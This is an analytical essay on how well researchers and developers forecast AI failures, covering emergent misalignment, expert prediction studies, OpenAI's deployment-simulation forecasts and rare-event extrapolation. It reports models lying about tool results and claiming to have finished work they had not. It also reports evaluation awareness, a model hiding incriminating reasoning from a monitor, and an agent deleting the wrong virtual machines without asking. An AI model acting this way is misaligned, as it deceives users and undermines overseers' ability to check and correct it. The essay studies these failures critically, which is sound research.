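Before publishing their results on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The respondents judged how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones. They found the real ones highly surprising, according to Evans's announcement, which the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called the survey "a little survey" and said he knew of no earlier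 theory that predicted this kind of generalisation. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, also states that, as far as the team knew, nobody had predicted it.

The survey is useful mainly because it was done before publication. After publication, several people on Twitter said the result was obvious, since anyone who trains a model to undermine its users in one area should expect it to do so in others. Some may have thought so beforehand, but hindsight bias would produce the same messages.

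The respondents' ratings of surprise show that they did not expect this kind of failure. They did not forecast how often it would happen, so the factor by which they were wrong about the 20 per cent can't be calculated. The survey also can't show how often AI researchers are surprised in general. Teams have little reason to survey their colleagues about a result that everyone expected, so they mostly run surveys about surprising ones.

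### How large the surprise was

The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the team selected, and the effect was much weaker on a broader set that they had registered in advance. The rate also varied between models, and in the comments on their post the team put it at about 5 per cent for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. One reader tried eight questions on that model, saw nothing wrong and asked whether he had made a mistake. At a rate of 5 per cent, eight answers, one per question, would all look normal about two times in three.

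Later critics have questioned what the rate measures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that it depends on the judge (usually another language model that scores the answers), the score below which an answer counts as misaligned, and the choice of questions. It also found that models with similar overall rates could differ a lot in which behaviours had changed. The post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that some of the effect is ordinary overfitting. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice may offer financial advice when asked "What is your wish?", which is a bad answer but weak evidence of hostility to humans.

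*Position* (2026) argues that research on humanlike misalignment needs stronger evidence. Its experiments fine-tuned models on harmless but odd preferences, then asked them eight of the original questions. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 per cent were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones. Another group had reported 4.0 per cent for deliberately misaligned code. If harmless data can produce similar rates, a low rate after training on insecure code doesn't show that the insecurity caused it. This objection applies less to the original GPT-4o experiment, where the rate was several times higher and the model trained on secure code showed no misalignment.

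*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. A handful of good examples appeared to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this improvement depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data and largely disappeared when the lengths matched.

The respondents were still wrong, because they were judging whether broad misalignment would appear at all, and it did. But the misalignment was less consistent than the headline figure suggests, and a forecaster who expected it to happen occasionally in some models would have been closer to the truth than one who expected a model that was evil throughout.

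### Could anyone have predicted it?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is predictable after all. When a model reads a prompt, it represents the prompt internally as a long list of numbers, and prompts that the model treats as similar get similar lists. They did the following:

1. They ran the original model, before any harmful training, on the training prompts and took the average of the resulting lists.
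2. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the harmful data and had another model score its answers to the test prompts for "evilness", from 0 to 100.
4. They checked whether prompts closer to the training data drew worse answers.

As predicted, evilness fell as distance increased in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness fell with every increase in distance. For models without the harmful training, it was −0.07. Training examples written as requests for advice also caused much more misalignment than the same content written as code.

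The correlation probably overstates somewhat how well the method predicts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the noise from individual prompts. They also reported the correlation from the best layer of each network, although the pattern appeared in many layers. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of human raters.

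A developer with white-box access could calculate these distances before fine-tuning and use them to predict which prompts are more likely to draw bad answers if the training makes the model misaligned. The developer would still need to suspect that training on insecure code could affect conversations about dinner parties, but by 2026 that was well known in the field. Li and colleagues have made a known kind of failure much easier to predict, but they haven't shown that anyone could have anticipated it before it was discovered, which is what the survey was about.

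### Which research idea will work better

Researchers might do better on questions that resemble their daily work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave AI researchers descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had done better on more benchmarks (standard tests) when both were tested. The answers came from published papers.

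Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic. The group judged 45 pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each. The majority vote of the five researchers on each topic was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, no better than guessing. Counting only the most accurate researcher in each topic raises this to 60 per cent, but nobody could have identified those researchers before seeing the results.

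The team's own AI system got 29 pairs right, or 64.4 per cent. It was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a tool for finding older papers. The team calls its lead over the experts a large margin, but the lead was seven pairs, and with only 45 pairs each score could be off by about 15 percentage points through chance. The system's score of 77 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts did not attempt, is better evidence for it. Wen and colleagues also describe the 45 pairs as challenging, so the experts might have done better than chance on ordinary ones.

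The experts often made the mistake of favouring the more mathematically complex idea when it had failed. It seems easy for a reviewer to make the same mistake about a safety method, because an elaborate safeguard can look more reassuring than a simple one.

Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, and Wen and colleagues concluded that such models were no better than random guessing. Their scoring makes that conclusion hard to judge. They asked each model about every pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted it wrong if its answer changed, whereas the human experts answered only once. Under that rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent, and one that always chose the first idea would score zero. A score of 52 per cent could therefore reflect some skill along with a lot of inconsistency.

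### Agreement without accuracy

Companies often test a change to a web page with an *A/B test*, in which they randomly show visitors either the old or the new version and see which group buys more. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of such tests to predict the winners of 50 real ones from pictures of the two pages. The old and new pages had won 25 tests each, all by statistically significant margins.

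The practitioners were right 48.5 per cent of the time. They were right about as often when they were confident (49.3 per cent), and a majority vote of all 15 was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Their true accuracy could be anywhere between about 38 and 59 per cent, so they may have had a little skill, but too little to detect with 50 tests.

They agreed with each other much more than with the outcomes. Dooskin measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. The average between two practitioners was 0.53, and between the practitioners and the real outcomes it was −0.03. When judges share their errors like this, adding more of them helps very little. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their answers, they are worth roughly

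n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With *n* = 15 and ρ = 0.54, this gives 15 / 8.56, or about 1.8. The practitioners had presumably learned the same rules of thumb about what makes a good page.

Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of A/B tests, so it benefits when humans score poorly. But the paper also reports that Squoosh's AI judge showed only weak skill over 330 tests, and that the evidence was inconclusive for the half with trustworthy outcomes. A planned check of the judge's most confident answers did not reproduce an earlier good result, though it covered only 33 answers.

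Dooskin cites an older and larger exercise that had a similar result. Ronny Kohavi, a specialist in online experiments, gave more than 200 practitioners eight real A/B tests and offered a prize for getting six right. Nobody won, and the average score was 2.3 out of 8. That is close to chance if "no clear difference" was a third possible answer, but well below chance if there were only two options.

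Predicting what shoppers will do differs from predicting how a chatbot will fail, and a few pictures leave out most of what determines sales. The result about agreement probably applies more easily to AI systems. If five engineers with similar training all consider a failure unlikely, their unanimity may be little more informative than one engineer's opinion. Adding a reviewer who makes different mistakes would help, even if that reviewer is no more accurate than the others.

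### Current AI systems and the pace of progress

Wen's comparison used models from 2025, and newer ones are much better at research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models against 24 human experts on eight unpublished AI research tasks. Each model or expert proposed experiments, a separate AI system coded and ran them, and the model or expert used the results to make the next proposal. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip.

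The score is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it reached the result in less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The best models' scores have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

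Choosing a good experiment requires some sense of what will happen, but the feedback makes the task very different from a forecast. A researcher who guesses wrong can try something else and still finish with an excellent result, whereas Wen's experts had one attempt at each pair. So *TasteVal* is a good reason not to rely on the 2025 scores for untuned models, but it doesn't measure how well Opus 5.5 would predict failures.

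People have also had trouble predicting how fast AI models would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, reported in 2026 that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Errors in forecasting what AI systems can do can lead to errors in predicting how they will fail. Emergent misalignment, for example, was almost absent in GPT-4o-mini, stronger in GPT-4o and stronger still in GPT-4.1. A team that expected its next model to be only slightly more capable might test a small model, find no misalignment and fail to anticipate it in the larger one.

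### Predicting one's own system

Almost all of these forecasters judged something that other people had made. The mechanics hadn't designed the car, and Wen's researchers chose between ideas from other people's papers (the study discarded an answer if the researcher had read about both ideas). The experiments therefore show more about specialist knowledge than about the advantages of having made the thing being judged.

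There is limited evidence about how well builders predict results. Dooskin cites a finding that only 10 to 20 per cent of the changes that experts designed and tested at Google and Bing improved their main target. The designers knew their own products and had plenty of data. But they may not have expected every change to succeed, since tests are easy to run and a sensible team will try some changes it thinks are unlikely to work.

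Betley and colleagues chose the training data, fine-tuned the model and knew that every answer in the data was insecure. According to Li and colleagues, Betley's team still discovered emergent misalignment by accident. The team had nearly everything an insider could have except access to GPT-4o's internals, which OpenAI did not share. OpenAI's staff had that kind of access to GPT-5.4 when they forecast its failure rates, and they recorded numerical forecasts that others could check.

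## Developers' forecasts checked after release

The most direct way to test designers' foresight is for a developer to predict in writing how a new model will behave, release it, and then count how often it behaves that way. OpenAI has published several such forecasts. The earliest predicted a model's capabilities rather than its failures.

### Forecasts of GPT-4's abilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made by training much smaller models in a similar way and extending the trend. One was for the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computation, so OpenAI fitted the curve

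L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

where C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation the company used. It fitted this curve to models that had at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code was very close to the forecast.

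Chatbot users don't see a model's loss, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in a test called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training finished. The forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one for which OpenAI plotted the results. OpenAI says they were almost as good for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems, but readers can't check those results.

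Extrapolating from smaller models works only if the trend continues. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI doesn't say that it had forecast GPT-4's score on this task, and it gives the reversal as an example of a result that is still hard to predict.

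*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.35. If it splits the rest evenly among three wrong answers, it will choose correctly, but if it gives 0.4 to one wrong answer, it will choose that one. So a forecaster who knows how the probability of the right answer grows with model size still can't be sure what the score will be.

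OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register more forecasts before training large models. A forecast of failures also has to allow for what users will ask.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation avoids guessing what users will ask by reusing what they have already asked. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
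2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix a way of measuring each one, in this case a written instruction for an AI grader. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close the forecast rates were.

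The railway company could do this by giving its next chatbot last month's passenger questions. The team would see only one new reply per conversation, not how passengers would react to it. Williams and colleagues simulated longer exchanges in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models that reason before answering (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). GPT-5 was the starting point, so they had 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of the three later models. Eleven categories were for content that OpenAI's rules restrict, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were for forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader.

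The forecasts may not hold for business customers, conversations with attached files, or users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models, because the sample left them out. The forecasts also can't cover failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts that limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

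### Will a failure become more common?

OpenAI already had another way to compare models before release, using *challenging prompts*, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than the old one, the company might expect it to fail more often in use.

Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). When they added categories that the challenging prompts don't cover, simulation was right for 84 per cent of changes of at least that size.

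The gap is partly due to the extremism prompts, which had become too easy and accounted for three of the challenging prompts' six errors. None of the models had failed on any of them, so the test predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. OpenAI could probably fix this by collecting harder prompts about extremism, but unlike simulation, this approach depends on someone noticing when the old prompts stop being useful.

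The 92 per cent also covers only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a developer can't know before release which rates those will be. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* left this condition out of its summary. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, simulation was right in 20 (74 per cent) and the challenging prompts in 16 (59 per cent).

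If a failure is going to become much more common, 92 per cent is a fair estimate of how often simulation will predict the right direction. For a team deciding whether to believe a predicted increase, 74 per cent is closer to the relevant figure, though it includes some errors that hardly matter. For example, simulation got the direction wrong for harmful advice about self-harm, but the rate only went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

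### How often will it happen?

OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 as equal to one from 10 to 100.

That correlation overstates the accuracy of the forecasts. Some failures are about a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster can achieve a high correlation just by knowing which are common. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 would have given a correlation of about 0.87 and, again, a median factor error of about 1.5.

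Williams and colleagues had chosen this assumption of no change as the main baseline for their method. The data did not support their registered hypothesis that simulation would beat it. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Outcome | Factor error of forecast | Factor error of "no change" |
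|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The registered test did not use factor error. It used a score that measures how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed the forecast. If r is the true rate and f is the forecast divided by r, the penalty for an imperfect forecast is approximately

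r(f − 1 − ln f)

when both rates are small. A perfect forecast has f = 1 and no penalty. Because the formula multiplies everything by r, forecasting half the true rate costs a hundred times as much for a failure that happens 300 times in 100,000 as for one that happens 3 times.

Two of the most common failures therefore had large effects on the result, but these almost cancelled out. Simulation gained a lot from its very accurate forecast for lying about tools (misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result). It lost slightly more on fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its chain of thought indicates that it isn't. Most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking.

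The researchers took the difference between the two methods' scores in each of the 20 categories and tried every combination of keeping or reversing the signs. About two-thirds of the combinations favoured simulation at least as much as the real data did (p = 0.66). This would be expected if simulation had no advantage, although 20 categories are too few to rule out a modest one.

Williams and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and to some built-in bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true change is small. In the nine categories whose rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation had a smaller factor error than assuming no change in only three. In the other eleven, its error was smaller in eight. Assuming no change is also a reasonable method, because it starts from measurements of a very similar model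 in real use, with real tools.

Developers who assume that a new model will fail as often as the last one get no warning when the rate changes. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. Simulation may be most useful for finding large changes, with the old rate as the default forecast when it finds none.

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The median error of 1.5 alone would suggest that forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low, so developers deciding whether to release a model should also allow for large underestimates.

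### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for a failure that OpenAI already knew about. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. For example, if a user asks what share of a country's electricity comes from wind, the model might type a division into the browser and present the result as a figure it had looked up. The arithmetic may be correct, but the user is misled about where the answer came from.

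The simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's staff would have done better here to assume no change from the rate they had already measured for GPT-5.2, which was too low by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

They also use calculator hacking as evidence that simulation can find new kinds of failure. They say their automated audit would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. They ran this check afterwards, when they already knew what had happened. Calculator hacking was an easy case because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. It was also the only new failure in the sample, so finding it is weak evidence of how often the audit works. An audit that finds only half of all new failures would have an even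 chance of finding this one. The researchers call the result "limited positive evidence".

Before seeing the outcome, the developers forecast that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a very low rate. After release, an audit of roughly 700,000 conversations found none. They concluded that there were none by assuming that the audit would find every new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. If the audit is bad at recognising unfamiliar behaviour, it could miss the same kind both in the simulation and after release, and the forecast would seem to have succeeded.

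OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of a monitor that rates the misbehaviour of coding agents from 0 to 4. OpenAI took cases that the monitor had rated 3 and removed the description of that kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95 per cent of them at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so the monitor could detect many new kinds of serious misbehaviour that no person would see. OpenAI said it was building further stages to send reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

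### Where the errors come from

A simulation can be wrong because it doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works, or because users ask the new model for different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own later conversations in the simulated environment. Call the resulting rate the replay rate. Then

forecast / outcome = (forecast / replay rate) × (replay rate / outcome)

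The first ratio on the right compares old and new conversations, with the model and the environment unchanged. The second compares the simulated environment with the real one. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

For the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or roughly 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves a browser tool, so it was probably especially sensitive to such differences.

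Developers can look for environment errors before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. If the simulation doesn't reproduce rates that the company has already measured, its forecasts for the next model deserve less trust. But nobody can check in advance how users will change their requests. All the models in the study belonged to one series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method will work as well when a model gains major new abilities. The results fit Turing's expectation that experience helps most with a familiar design, but the study didn't test an unfamiliar one.

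The rate being forecast also changes over time. For a typical misbehaviour, it varied more from week to week under the same model than it did between one model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives the model, rather than from users. Williams and colleagues now think it would be better to sample only the most recent conversations.

### Who made the forecasts, and who marked them

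OpenAI's staff built the model, made the forecasts and chose how to score them, using conversations that outsiders can't see. The main protection against bias was to register the forecasts and the tests in advance. They did this on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. On 20 April they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation, and on the next day they looked at the outcomes for the first time. They then found two errors in the registered figures and corrected them. The p-values changed a lot along the way:

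| Version | Simulation against no change | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis, after they saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts the team made before release did not beat either rival, the challenging prompts or the assumption of no change, at the usual 0.05 significance level. The revised forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts, but one of the errors had made that rival look worse than it was. After the correction the advantage was small, and Williams and colleagues say it should not be treated as confirmed. The other error was a mistyped rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of no change look much worse. OpenAI published both corrections even though they weakened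 the case for its own method, which is a good reason to trust the reporting but does not replace independent replication.

Using the same AI grader before and after release can also hide the grader's errors. If the grader misses about half of all harassment cases in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can look perfect even though the true rate is about twice the forecast. The study therefore measures how well OpenAI can predict its grader's output.

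This matters for fabricated facts, the category that hurt simulation's results the most. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives in this category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the category's grader is known to be less precise. Simulation may therefore have done better or worse against the assumption of no change than the result suggests.

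### Tests that look like tests

Developers who rely on ordinary safety tests also face the problem of *evaluation awareness*, in which a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI says in a post about models' reasoning on oversight that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each group of conventional tests, GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the transcripts as tests. It also labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

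Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working. The researchers therefore also searched the model's chain of thought. In the tests of alignment, between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of samples contained an explicit statement that this was such a test, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. More general reasoning about oversight, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of them and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. (A model may also notice a test without writing this down, and none of these searches would find that.)

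OpenAI chose the challenging prompts because earlier models had failed on them, which may be why they forecast less well than simulation. A developer that retrains its model until it handles those requests well may learn little about the requests it didn't collect. The model's ability to recognize a test probably doesn't explain the difference, since the challenging prompts are also real users' requests.

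### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has since published forecasts alongside new models. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, estimated that 0.056 per cent of the model's replies would break the harassment policy, and warned that its estimates had "sometimes significant biases". Three months later, the GPT-5.6 card said that OpenAI couldn't fairly compare those estimates with what had happened, because it had changed the simulation so much.

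In the new card, OpenAI forecast 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, compared with 56 for GPT-5.5 in the earlier card. Yet it also expected the two models to produce about the same amount of forbidden content on average, so much of the drop may come from changes in the measurement. Improving a forecasting method is sensible, but a company that also wants to check its forecasts has to keep using the old method long enough to do so. OpenAI says it will prioritize this in future.

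For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI put more weight on relative changes. It simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same old conversations and compared the results, so that any bias affecting both models equally would cancel out. It forecast about 40 per cent more forbidden sexual content, about 30 per cent fewer false claims to have completed work, and no calculator hacking. It counted a change as significant if the p-value was below 0.1 and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. At that threshold, a team making 20 comparisons should expect up to two false alarms, and OpenAI reported only four significant changes.

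One forecast in the GPT-5.6 card can be compared with an outcome. OpenAI simulated the model as a coding agent for its own employees, a role in which it can run programs and delete files. For safety, another AI system imitated the tools' replies. The simulation showed more actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case from real internal use, an employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking.

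OpenAI reports that monitoring of internal use showed an increase similar in size to the simulated one. The forecast was a useful success, since assuming no change would have missed the increase. But the simulation drew some of its tasks from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the company already had some experience of the model in use. The card also doesn't give the two increases as numbers in its text, so it is hard to judge how similar they were.

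The forecast covered only ordinary coding work. The worst known behaviour by OpenAI's agents that summer came during a cybersecurity evaluation, when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Replaying employees' coding tasks probably would not have shown how agents behave on nearly impossible hacking problems.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger simulation, with 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so OpenAI expected about half as much serious misbehaviour from Astra in internal use. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but Astra also seemed to suspect more often that it was being tested. Its chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work.

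OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement by looking only at tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious cases than GPT-5.6 Sol, so awareness that the models put into words cannot be the whole explanation. However, according to the same card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which is what the monitor reads. Some of the drop could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, and a comparison with real use that relied on the same monitor would miss it too.

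## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Some of the failures that worry developers most are too rare to turn up in a deployment simulation. Suppose a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison gas once in every 10 million conversations. The chance that this happens at least once in a test of a million conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 0.095

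or about 9.5 per cent. The developer would therefore probably get a clean test, and over the next billion conversations the chatbot would give out the instructions about 100 times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people now use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

### What a clean test rules out

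A clean test does limit how common a failure can be. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e<sup>−np</sup> = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

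After a million conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 per million, a calculation statisticians call the *rule of three*. A rate near that limit would still produce about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true rate could also be zero, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

Many safety tests are far smaller than this. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 attempts. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one in 930. By the same rule, Strigini's engineer, who judges that software will fail less than once in a billion hours, would need three billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure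 to support that claim.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the test conversations are a random sample of real use and that the grader recognises every failure.

### Measuring near misses

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot the same dangerous question 1,000 times and gets 997 refusals and three answers. If she had sent it only once, she would almost certainly have recorded a pass. A test can therefore yield more information if it measures how close each input comes to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to forecast failures in much larger deployments than they tested:

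1. Choose a failure and a random sample of inputs. For each input, estimate p, the probability that the model's reply will show the failure.
2. Turn each probability into a score, t = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a greater risk. A probability of one in a million scores −2.6, and a probability of one half scores 0.37.
3. Let S(t) be the share of inputs that score above t. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S(t) = a t + b, where a is negative.
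4. Extend the line. Among n inputs, about one should score above the level where S(t) = 1/n. At that level −log n = a t + b, so the forecast for the worst of n inputs is t = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Turn the score back into a probability, p = e<sup>−e<sup>−t</sup></sup>.

(The paper's own version of the formula in step 4 has a sign wrong, but this one follows from the line before it.)

For example, suppose the fitted line has a = −4 and b = −14. For 1,000 inputs, log n is 6.91, so the forecast score is −(6.91 − 14)/(−4) = −1.77, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3 per cent. Each further factor of ten in the number of inputs adds 0.58 to the score:

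| Number of inputs | Forecast score of the worst | Its probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.77 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | −1.20 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.62 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.05 | 35% |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 inputs once would almost certainly see no failures. The forecast suggests that among a million users, someone will find a question that causes a failure about one time in three.

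Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S(t) becomes close to a straight line at high scores. The theory doesn't guarantee that a given model's scores belong to the Gumbel type, or that a thousand inputs are enough to reach the straight part. Jones and colleagues relied mainly on testing the method in practice.

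### How accurate the forecasts were

The team, mostly from Anthropic, had an AI model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 harmful requests about chemical or biological substances. They calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would reply to each question with a particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

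Of these forecasts, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86 per cent when the team used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

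The straight line still did better than a normal curve fitted to all the scores. The normal curve's forecasts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight line. A developer would probably prefer forecasts that are too high, since an underestimate gives false reassurance.

A model can give the same harmful information in different words, so a test for one exact sentence can miss harmful replies. For a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word from the instructions. They used only substances for which none of 100 test questions had worked half the time. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most effective of the later questions would work more than half the time.

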